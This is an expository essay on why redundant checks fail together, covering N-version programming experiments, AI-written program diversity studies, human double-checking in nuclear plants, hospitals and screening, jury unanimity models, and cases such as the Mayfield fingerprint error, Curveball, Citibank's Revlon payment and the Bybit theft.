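Difficulty often comes from something many people would misunderstand, such as an ambiguous sentence in the specification. Bishop describes a less obvious source, which he calls error masking. He and his colleagues had studied programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. Some of the outputs were "yes" if any of several conditions was true, so a mistake in computing one condition was invisible whenever another condition was true. The mistake showed only when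 all the other conditions were false, and on those inputs the other team's mistakes showed as well. The visible failures of two programs could therefore coincide even if the mistakes behind them were unrelated. The missile program has many outputs of this kind, and Bishop suggests that it may be something of a worst case. If he is right, part of Knight and Leveson's tenfold excess comes from the structure of the task they chose.

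Approvers work in much the same way, because one good reason is enough to refuse a proposal. Suppose half of all harmful proposals have one flaw and half have three, and each approver has an independent 10% chance of missing any given flaw. An approver passes 10% of the proposals with one flaw and 0.1% of those with three, or 5.05% of all harmful proposals. Two approvers both pass 0.50%, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. This happens even though they share no briefing, training or adviser, because some proposals offer fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

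Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes pairs drawn at random from one pool of interchangeable programs, so a particular pair may do better or worse. The model also restricts how often three members of a pool can err together, which pairwise correlations alone do not. If each member errs on 5% of harmful proposals and any two err together on 2.09%, all three must err together on at least 0.0209² / 0.05, or about 0.87%. The treasurer, auditor and lawyer described earlier had these individual and pairwise rates but never all erred at once, so they cannot have come from one pool.

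### Blind spots in different places

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that come from different pools, for example because one team must use a different algorithm or programming language. Deliberately requiring such differences is forced diversity. Each method now has its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

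A covariance takes the place of the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Give each of the two approvers a separate blind spot of 2%. Each still errs on 3.06% of all other proposals, so each errs 5% of the time, as before. A proposal in the first approver's blind spot gets through only if the second makes an ordinary slip, and the reverse. The joint error rate is

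$$2 \times 0.02 \times 0.0306 + 0.96 \times 0.0306^2 \approx 0.0021$$

or 0.21%. This is a tenth of the rate for a common blind spot, and slightly below the 0.25% of independent approvers. Independent blind spots would overlap now and then by chance, and these never do.

| Part of the 2% blind spots that overlaps | Harmful proposals, out of 10,000, that both approvers pass |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
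| One fiftieth (as chance would give) | 25 |
| A tenth | 40 |
| Half | 115 |
| All | 209 |

Moving an approver's blind spot without shrinking it helps more here than adding approvers who share the same blind spot, since ten such approvers still pass 200 harmful proposals. But the table also shows that the benefit shrinks quickly with overlap. If a tenth of the blind spots overlap, the two approvers pass nearly twice as many harmful proposals as they would with no overlap.

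Negative covariance occurs in real programs, though rarely. Bishop found pairs of faults in the reactor programs that almost never caused failures together, because one could only produce a false "yes" and the other only a false "no". Two people with biases like these make a safe pair for judging harmful proposals, since the one whose only mistakes are needless refusals will never join in a wrong approval. The drawback is that this person also blocks sound proposals.

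Varying only the tools helps less. In the experiments that Bishop reviews, the choice of programming language had little relation to the number of common faults. He prefers diversity at a higher level where possible, because separately written programs will all be wrong if their shared specification is wrong. Nuclear plants apply this principle by combining physically different ways of shutting down a reactor.

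### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Several versions cost several times as much as one, and the money could go into testing a single version instead. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality deciding by majority would be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program made with the same effort, even though the three programs' failures are dependent. He added that this advantage grows as the target reliability rises.

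Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, replied that Hatton's conclusion depends on an untested assumption that the ratio of one program's failure rate to that of a three-program vote increases as programs improve. They checked this against Knight and Leveson's data by removing the worst programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The ratio is 19 with all 27 programs, falls to 7 after four removals, then rises to 47 after nine and 92 after fifteen. The trend is uneven but mostly upward, as Hatton assumed.

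NASA's programs show the opposite trend. The researchers ran them with six combinations of simulated sensor faults. In the four where a single program failed on fewer than one input in 2,000, voting cut the failure rate only by a factor of 2 to 5. In the two where single programs were least reliable, it cut the rate by factors of 64 and 12. This spread also makes it hard to give one figure for how much voting helped. Knight and Leveson's table implies a factor of about 30, while Bishop cites an estimate of only 4.

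Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, and that it is very difficult to know in advance which will happen. The running example shows how both can happen. Three approvers who share the 2% blind spot and decide by majority pass 2.27% of harmful proposals, compared with 5% for one approver, a ratio of 2.2. If better training halves their separate slips but not the blind spot, the rates are 2.07% and 3.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.7. If it halves the blind spot but not the slips, the rates are 1.27% and 4.0%, and the ratio rises to 3.2. Improvement therefore increases the relative benefit of voting when it removes shared errors, and reduces it when it removes errors that voting would have caught anyway.

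An organisation choosing between three ordinary approvers and one excellent one therefore has to know what kind of errors they make. In the example, a single approver who passed 2.27% of harmful proposals would do as well as the three, and might be cheaper. Hatton may well be right about many projects, but nobody can assume so without measuring how dependent the errors are, and joint failures are so rare in good systems that measuring this takes a very long time.

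### Programs written by AI

Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, and AI coding systems have largely removed it. In 2026, three research teams tested whether the versions these systems write fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. The study used 23 AI models and five coding agents, which are systems that let a model write, run and correct code on its own. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200-input screening. Over half of the 48 never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently, a gap of 29 standard deviations.

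That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, though it is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, far more than any other. A program that fails so often will have failures that coincide with those of others by chance, so it alone accounts for about three-quarters of the expected 115. Within each programming language, the observed count was between 17 and 155 times the expected one.

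Most of the joint failures came from a geometry mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the triangle is long and flat. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

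Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, a factor of 3, compared with a factor of 19 for the students' programs. It protected very well against a single bad program, since no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, but it could not help when two of the three failed on the same input. Ron and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence that the technique is useful, because 68% of the groups of three had no failures at all. This is a fair point, although 56% of the single programs had none either. The experiment also covers only one specification, and the models learned from overlapping text and code.

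*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used many more tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. It kept only programs that passed three basic tests. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a vote among three 90%, and a vote among five 91%. The two votes achieved 43% and 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from the same model, that share dropped below 30%. Asking a model for unconventional solutions hardly changed which tests its programs failed. Many of the twelve models were small or older, and stronger ones would make fewer errors. The stronger models in the study failed on more distinctive inputs, but repeated attempts by any one of them still tended to fail on the same inputs.

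Nogueira and colleagues also separated ordinary inputs from edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, and found that failures overlapped more on the edge cases. Eckhardt and Lee's model would lead us to expect this if difficulty is concentrated there. This is worrying for approvers, because the proposals that most need a second opinion are often the unusual ones.

Pairing human-written programs with AI-written ones gave better results. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, combined AI-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a programming contest site before such AI systems existed. A pair failed only if both programs failed, just as a harmful proposal that needs two approvals passes only if both approvers consent. For one of the three problems, they compared pools of programs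 that failed on average once in 100,000 inputs. Pairs of human-written programs were 212 times more reliable than single programs, pairs of AI-written programs 119 times, and mixed pairs 407 times.

Mixed pairs also did best in most of the other comparisons, and for one problem some of them failed together less often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative covariance was possible. Still, if two programs each failed independently on one in 100,000 inputs, the pair would be 100,000 times more reliable than either program alone, so an improvement of 407 times is less than 1% of what independence would give. The largest improvements are also the least certain, because they come from pools in which nearly every program is perfect and one remaining type of fault can determine the result.

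### A setting that three teams got wrong

Separately written programs can still fail together, as happened on a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Different teams write Ethereum's transaction-checking software, called clients, to the same rules, so that a bug in one need not cause the whole network to err. On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, the test network. Soon afterwards, according to Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, the clients Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block of transactions.

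The cause was the address of the contract that receives deposits from validators, the participants who vouch for new blocks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five client teams had not set the correct address for Holesky, where it differs from the one on Ethereum's main network and every other test network. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) reports that the network split. The other two clients, Erigon and Reth, worked correctly, but so much of the network ran the faulty software that it had trouble building a stable chain.

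The teams had written different code, but the mistake was in a value that each team had to supply, so better code would not have helped. A 3-of-5 vote among the clients would have accepted the invalid block, while a rule requiring all five to agree would have rejected it. Similarly, when approvers work separately but must each enter the same account number or exchange rate, several may get it wrong if it is easy to get wrong.

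### How far programs resemble approvers

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies beyond software, wherever separate people judge the same cases and some cases are harder than others. It therefore covers approvers who read the same file. Approvers can also misread an ambiguous policy, much as programmers misread an ambiguous specification.

Knight and Leveson's numbers do not carry over to approvers as easily. Their programs failed together ten times as often as they would have by chance. The maximum for this ratio depends on the individual failure rate, because two programs or approvers cannot fail together more often than either fails alone. It is over 1,400 for programs that each fail 7 times in 10,000, but only 20 for approvers who each err on 5% of harmful proposals. It is therefore better to use the model and make new estimates of how difficult the proposals are.

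People also have advantages over programs. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, but a tired approver may spot the problem the next morning. Such lapses are probably closer to independent than design faults are, and they are the errors a second approver is best at catching. An approver can also notice something the instructions never mentioned and call someone to ask about it.

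Approvers are worse off than programs in another respect. When two programs fail on the same input, their wrong outputs may differ, and the difference is a warning. Approvers can only consent or refuse, so two who are wrong about the same request always give the same answer, and Joseph's defence of N-version programming does not apply. An organisation could recover some of the warning by asking approvers to write down their reasons, or the amount and recipient they believe they are approving, before they see anyone else's answer.

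Finally, a program does the same calculation whether it runs alone or beside 26 others, but people may take less care when they know someone else is checking too.

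## Do human double-checks fail independently?

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents need to know how often a second person will miss the first one's mistake. In 1980 they had no direct data on this from nuclear plants, so Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) offered a model that analysts still use.

### Five levels of dependence

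The model starts from k, the second person's error rate when working alone. If the first person has made the mistake, the second person's chance of making it too lies between k and 1. Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence across this range. The table applies them to two approvers who each pass 5% of harmful proposals.

| Dependence | Second person's error rate, given the first's error | With k = 5% | Harmful proposals, out of 10,000, that both pass |
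|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 25 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 9.75% | 49 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 18.6% | 93 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 52.5% | 263 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 500 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five formulas as one weighted average:

$$P(\text{second errs}\mid\text{first erred}) = a + (1-a)\,k$$

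The weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When both people have the same error rate k, a equals their error correlation. They both err with probability k(a + (1 − a)k), and subtracting k² and dividing by k(1 − k) leaves a. A moderately dependent pair therefore has a correlation of 0.14 and a highly dependent pair 0.5. The approvers in the running example fall between these, at 0.39, and the second approver passes about 42% of the harmful proposals that the first has passed.

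Swain and Guttmann chose the weights by judgment. They first considered a logarithmic scale, which gave joint error rates they thought unrealistically low. They then tried four roughly equal steps, but that made the jump from zero to low dependence too large. For two people who each err 1% of the time, that jump raised the chance of a joint error from 1 in 10,000 to 25 in 10,000. The final weights gave answers they found believable, and they asked analysts to replace the weights with real data wherever it existed.

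Yang and Park point out that the formulas have no documented technical basis, although analysts have applied them unchanged for more than forty years. They estimated the parameter *a* from student operators' errors on a simplified nuclear simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The paired actions were also successive steps by the same student, so the results are weak evidence about two people checking each other.

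### What raises or lowers dependence

According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence rises when two actions are close together in time and place or serve the same function. It also rises when the people performing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. When analysts are unsure which of two levels of dependence to assign, Swain and Guttmann advise choosing the higher. They consider complete dependence between two people unusual and zero dependence even rarer.

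When someone checks a tax return, the second check can depend on the first to different degrees. If they add up a column of figures again in the same direction, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding the column in the other direction lowers the dependence, though a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If they wait a day and start afresh, the arithmetic is practically independent, but they will probably repeat any misreading of an ambiguous instruction. A tax firm that receives a believable but wrong list of expenses depends completely on the customer for those figures, however well it calculates.

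Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often a checker in a nuclear plant misses an error that is there to be seen.

| Kind of check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking a measurement | 1% |
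| One person reads out the steps and checks while the other performs them | 50% |

These figures are extrapolated mainly from studies in which factory inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. The inspectors found a smaller share when defects were rare, when they only watched passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. Most approvers work under all three conditions.

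Swain and Guttmann attribute many missed errors to expectation. A checker who believes a colleague is reliable expects to see correct work, and may fail to notice an error in plain view. In their most extreme estimate, a supervisor has a 90% chance of wrongly believing that a valve has been reopened when the operator told to do it has forgotten.

Swain and Guttmann doubt that a long series of checkers helps much. In an experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the next two found about 15% each. If the second inspector had independently caught 45% of the remaining defects, that inspection would have found about 25%. Later inspections were much less effective, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing more. The inspectors were experienced, knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. In ordinary plant work, Swain and Guttmann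 expected later checkers to regard the task as "make-work", and they advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers of a routine task.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

The best field evidence comes from hospitals, because many require a second nurse to check certain drugs. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 85% of the hospitals that answered required a double-check for intravenous drugs and 97% for injected chemotherapy.

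Guidance for nurses asks for a blind check, in which the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before learning anything from the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports observational research by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

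These nurses would have passed a compliance audit, but they made too few blind checks for anyone to estimate the benefit, so their results do not show that blind checks fail. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that also found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review did not define an independent check or did not record whether nurses made one.

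Double-checks can also be incomplete. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors and hazards while preparing and giving an opioid. They identified or avoided a median of six out of eight, but they completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check, and fewer than half checked the dose.

### Two readers for one mammogram

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports results from breast screening in a region of the Netherlands where the second reader does not know the first reader's decision. Adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings, a gain of 13%, and the share of women called back for more tests from 3.0% to 3.6%. About one in seven or eight of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in five of the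 first reader's recalls. Studies by Posso and colleagues, which the article cites, found a smaller gain, from 4.2–4.8 cancers per 1,000 to 4.6–5.2.

Some of the extra cancers that a second reader finds may matter less than the others. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites English data in which cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and of lower grade, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early can save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

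In the United Kingdom, a third reader settles disagreements, so the system is equivalent to a 2-of-3 rule. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that this step reduces recalls while losing very few cancers, as the threshold formula predicts.

The same article reports that blinded readers find more cancers than readers who can see the earlier decision, but also recall more women. Blinding therefore seems to help, but blinded readers may find more cancers simply because they are more willing to recall a woman when they don't know that a colleague has cleared her image. The evidence was evidently not enough to settle the guidance, since European guidelines used to recommend blinding and the latest version recommends it only for research studies. UK reporting systems allow the second reader to look up the first reader's opinion.

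Screening data also undercount the errors that matter most here, cancers that both readers miss. The programme records a normal result, and the mistake appears only if the woman is diagnosed later.

### Four examiners and one fingerprint

In 2004 four experienced fingerprint examiners agreed on a wrong identification. After the Madrid train bombings that March, Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, whose laboratory attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. The authorities arrested him on 6 May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian national, Ouhnane Daoud, according to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

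The main account of the error is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Its chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment*, gives enough detail to work out what each examiner knew before he judged the print.

An examiner named Green made the first comparison. He had run the print through a computer system holding the fingerprints of more than 47 million people, and Mayfield's was among the closest candidates it returned. He also knew the case was prominent. A second examiner, Massey, verified the identification, and the unit chief, Wieners, also examined it. Both already knew Green's conclusion. The last examiner was Kenneth Moses, an expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers selected and the court appointed. He later described how his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's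 identification", so he too knew the others' conclusion.

The FBI had asked seven outside specialists to review the error soon after it came to light. They concluded that the examinations by Massey and Wieners were "tainted" because both men already knew Green's conclusion, and they recommended blind verification. The Inspector General's staff, who had more time and better images, put more weight on how similar the prints were. Examiners compare small features, such as points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Green had marked 15 that the Madrid print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of them also matched Daoud's finger, at least approximately, and other examiners later used those ten to identify Daoud. Moses said he had never seen or read of two different people's prints sharing even eight.

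This was a hard case for any examiner, in the sense of Eckhardt and Lee's model of program failures, and the computer search had helped make it hard. A search of millions of people for the closest match will also find the innocent person whose print is most likely to confuse an examiner. Ken Smith, one of the outside specialists, had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had begun with a computer search.

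Green also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. Five of his 15 features correspond to nothing on Daoud's finger, and none of those five was among the seven he had marked for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print. The Inspector General's staff concluded that Mayfield's print had led the FBI examiners to expect these features and so to read them into a blurred image.

A blind check would have kept Green's conclusion from Massey and Wieners, but the two prints were very similar and might still have misled them. They would have had a better chance of avoiding the error if they had also marked the features of the Madrid print before seeing Mayfield's, because the prints differed in ways that should have alerted them. The Spanish police disagreed with the FBI and pointed to another suspect. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reports that the Inspector General blamed the laboratory's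 failure to heed the Spanish police on overconfidence in its own examiners. By then several people had signed off on the FBI's answer, but their agreement provided much less separate evidence than their number suggested.

### Less effort and more deference

Massey and Wieners each knew a colleague's answer. Knowing that someone else will look can also affect a checker, because responsibility is shared and a mistake seems less likely to matter. Swain and Guttmann reject the common fear that operators become so careless when they know about a check that the plant would be safer without one, because carelessness would have to add more errors than the checker removes. If the checker misses 10% of errors, the first person would have to make ten times as many before the check did harm. If the checker misses half, twice as many would be enough.

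Suppose instead that both approvers become less careful. If their errors are independent, each one's error rate would have to rise from 5% to about 22% before the pair passed as many harmful proposals as one careful approver. With the shared 2% blind spot, it would have to rise to about 19%. Either increase would take a great deal of carelessness, so two people who both examine the proposal will nearly always do better than one.

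Deference is more dangerous, because if the second approver signs whatever the first has signed, the pair does no better than the first alone. If the first also checks less carefully because a second signature is coming, the pair does worse than a single approver who knows that nobody else will check. Both reactions are natural, and each approver may believe that the other is doing the real check.

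Rank probably makes deference worse. In the handbook's estimates, a supervisor who checks a novice misses half as many errors as a routine checker, because the supervisor expects mistakes. By the same reasoning, a junior employee who checks a senior's work should miss more, though Swain and Guttmann give no figure. A junior approver who sees a problem must still decide whether to say so. An organisation that collects signatures from the most senior person down gives each later approver a reason to doubt their own objections.

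### When every consent is needed

Approvers who are neither lazy nor afraid can also discount their doubts. Under a unanimity rule, a vote affects the outcome only if everyone else has consented, and their consent is evidence that the proposal is sound (see the discussion of Condorcet's theorem). *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes what happens when every juror reasons this way.

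To see how the argument applies to approvers, suppose that each forms a private impression of the proposal that is right 70% of the time. The impressions are independent, harmful and sound proposals are equally common, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If everyone else votes honestly, an approver with doubts does better to consent. But if everyone always consents, the consents contain no information and there is no longer any reason to ignore a doubt. The equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing behaviour alone, lies between the two. Approvers with a good impression always consent, and those with a bad one consent with probability s, where

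$$\left(\frac{0.7+0.3\,s}{0.3+0.7\,s}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

The fraction compares how often an approver consents to a sound proposal and to a harmful one. The equation holds when the other approvers' consents exactly offset one approver's private doubt. For five approvers, s is about 0.58, so people who think the proposal is harmful sign it more often than not.

| Approvers, all of whom must consent | Harmful proposals passed, honest votes | Harmful proposals passed, strategic votes | Sound proposals passed, honest votes | Sound proposals passed, strategic votes |
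|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 34% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17.8% | 17% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.3% | 3% | 52% |

With strategic approvers, adding people beyond the second makes wrong approvals more common. Even very large groups pass about 23% of harmful proposals. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the persistence of this error under unanimity the Jury Paradox. Strategic voting is still reasonable, because five honest approvers block 83% of sound proposals, and when both errors are equally bad, voting strategically reduces the total number of mistakes.

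The result weakens when wrong approvals are much worse than wrong refusals. In the group of five, where the odds in the proposal's favour were about 13 to 1, the doubter should refuse if a harmful proposal does more than about 13 times as much damage as a sound one does good. With ten approvers, the threshold is about 880 times, so in a larger group the potential harm must be much greater relative to the benefit before a doubter should refuse.

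Real people behave partly as the model predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction although their private information indicated innocence. But the groups' decisions matched the theory less well, and unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority voting did. Enough subjects must have voted honestly that one person's refusal to convict still protected the innocent.

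*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) objects to the model because real juries can talk before they vote, and a split jury leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. If the model includes either feature, honest voting can be an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then makes the fewest errors of any rule. An approver's refusal is often like a mistrial, because it usually sends a proposal back for more work and seldom ends it. An approver who knows this has much less reason to suppress a doubt, but the temptation returns when a refusal would end the matter, for example because a deadline is about to pass.

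### Can another checker reduce safety?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear facilities may make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes three mechanisms from Sagan's paper: common-mode error (one cause defeats several safeguards), social shirking, and overcompensation (people take more risks because they feel protected). Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Simulating a generic system can show that these effects are possible, but not how often they occur.

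Sagan's argument applies less directly to approvers than to guards. A guard has access and weapons, so each new guard is also an added risk. When approval must be unanimous, as noted earlier, adding an approver lets through more harmful proposals only if it changes what other people do. For instance, five busy approvers might need a short summary where two would have read the whole file.

Overcompensation is a more serious concern. In the running example, three approvers with a common blind spot let through one harmful proposal in 50, compared with one in 20 for a single approver. If staff feel protected and put forward two and a half times as many harmful proposals, the benefit disappears. An organisation that assumes its approvers err independently will believe that only one in 8,000 gets through, so it may see no reason to filter proposals before they reach the approvers.

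The best reply to Sagan is that a second person does catch slips. Dutch readers found 13% more cancers when a second reader also looked, and later inspectors at the electronics plant kept finding defects that the first had missed. In the intensive care study of omitted antibiotics and similar drugs, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of a missed dose, although that figure rests on only 11 omissions among 260 checked prescriptions. These checks could help without the full independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes, as long as the first person's lapse had not affected the later checker when they looked.

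In the running example, the second approver stops 97% of the harmful proposals that the first approves because of an independent slip, and none of those that fall in a blind spot they share. A second signature is therefore well worth having when someone may have typed the wrong payment amount, but it will do little if both people have misunderstood what the contract requires them to pay.

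## What happens when approvers rely on the same information?

Other things besides a misunderstood contract can mislead several approvers at once. The approvers may all rely on reports from one informant, read the same screen or briefing, or learn what the others think before they decide.

### A hundred reports from one informant

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged, with "high confidence", that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on claims that Iraq was making them in mobile laboratories. The presidential WMD Commission investigated after the invasion, and its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) concludes that the agencies were wrong and that almost all the evidence for the laboratories came from one man.

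An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball had told his story to a foreign intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, distributed almost 100 reports from him. Three other informants supplied one report each. One of the three later recanted. Defense HUMINT had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again within two months. The agencies' joint estimate nevertheless attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources".

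The number of reports is misleading when they all come from one informant. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the laboratories exist or do not. An honest informant describes them only if they exist, but one informant in five is a fabricator who would describe them whether or not they exist. The first report raises the odds that they exist to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. A hundredth report from the same man leaves the odds at 5 to 1, because a fabricator would also have kept reporting. One report from each of three informants whose honesty is independent would raise the odds to 125 to 1.

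The warning that there was only one source disappeared over time. In December 2000 an intelligence report referred to "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that the agencies could not confirm it. In September 2002 the Director of Central Intelligence told Senate committees "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. Senators could not tell from this how little evidence there was. The commission found a similar effect in the President's daily briefing, where repeated articles on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from one source.

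Anyone who relied on the estimate assumed that somebody had checked the informant, Curveball. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" and left that job to the analysts. The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and it was. CIA officers heard of problems, including a foreign intelligence service's view that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators. They told the CIA's biological weapons analysts, who kept their confidence in him, but some of the warnings never reached analysts at other agencies.

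The same thing happened with a claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. The agencies had three reports on the deal, which all turned out to come from one set of forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgeries as soon as it saw them. One document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA could have examined the papers in October 2002 but didn't do so for about six months.

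Better sourcing might not have been enough. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, and analysts now treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, some analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. This shared expectation was a second common cause of error, and could have led them to explain away an honest informant too.

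### Three reviewers at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank was handling loans for the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank meant to send lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million, which paid off loans that were not due for another three years.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could complete this transaction only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then diverted the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in New York found that this required changing three settings, but the staff changed only one.

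Under the bank's "six-eye" review procedure, one person entered such a payment, a second checked it and a third, a more senior manager, gave final approval. Furman found that all three believed the one setting was enough, although according to the software's manual it was not. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

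The rule would have worked if the second and third reviewers had known something the first did not, or had checked the payment in another way. Instead, all three looked at the same screen with the same false belief about what it meant. They could have caught the error without understanding the settings, because the outgoing total was about 115 times the intended one, but their review did not include comparing the two.

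Furman ruled in 2021 that the lenders could keep about $500 million they had not returned. An appeals court set this ruling aside in 2022, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December. The bank got its money back, but the rule it had relied on offered no protection against this mistake.

### The signers at Bybit

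Citibank's screen displayed the true settings, but its staff misread them. In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion because its signers' screens showed false information. Thieves had tampered with the software Bybit used to collect approvals, which came from an outside company called Safe. Although the theft was deliberate, the signers all made the same honest mistake.

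Bybit was making a routine transfer between two of its own accounts. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives all had to sign, according to the Oman Observer (2025). The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the screen showed what appeared to be a legitimate transfer to the intended destination. Zhou said that all the signers saw the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*, but their signatures authorised something other than the transfer they saw.

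The cryptography worked as described in NIST's bulletin on threshold schemes, since no operator could have moved the money alone. Bybit also said outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in on its own systems. But three signatures provide three checks only if at least one signer can see what the transaction does without relying on the shared screen. The signers' separate hardware devices could have provided that independent view, but an expert in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved the transfer without checking its full details on them.

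The Wilson Center lists other missing checks, such as simulating the transaction before signing, reading its raw data and delaying large withdrawals. More signers using the same screen would have added almost no protection, because the false display would have misled anyone who trusted it. But raw transaction data is hard to read, and people who have approved hundreds of routine transfers have little reason to suspect the next one.

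### Early deciders and shared evidence

Most approvers have only some of their information in common. They all read the same file, but one may also call the supplier while another looks up an old contract. Stickler, Ott and colleagues modelled such groups in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (2023) and found that the order in which people decide matters even if they never communicate.

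In one model, each person collects pieces of evidence one at a time and weighs them correctly. At each step there is a fixed chance that everyone sees the same piece; otherwise each person sees a separate one. Each person decides once they reach a fixed level of confidence. If all the evidence is separate, early and late decisions are equally accurate. If some is shared, the first person to decide is less accurate than someone working alone, and accuracy rises almost steadily with the order of decision. In groups of 100, early deciders could be less accurate than late ones by as much as 20%.

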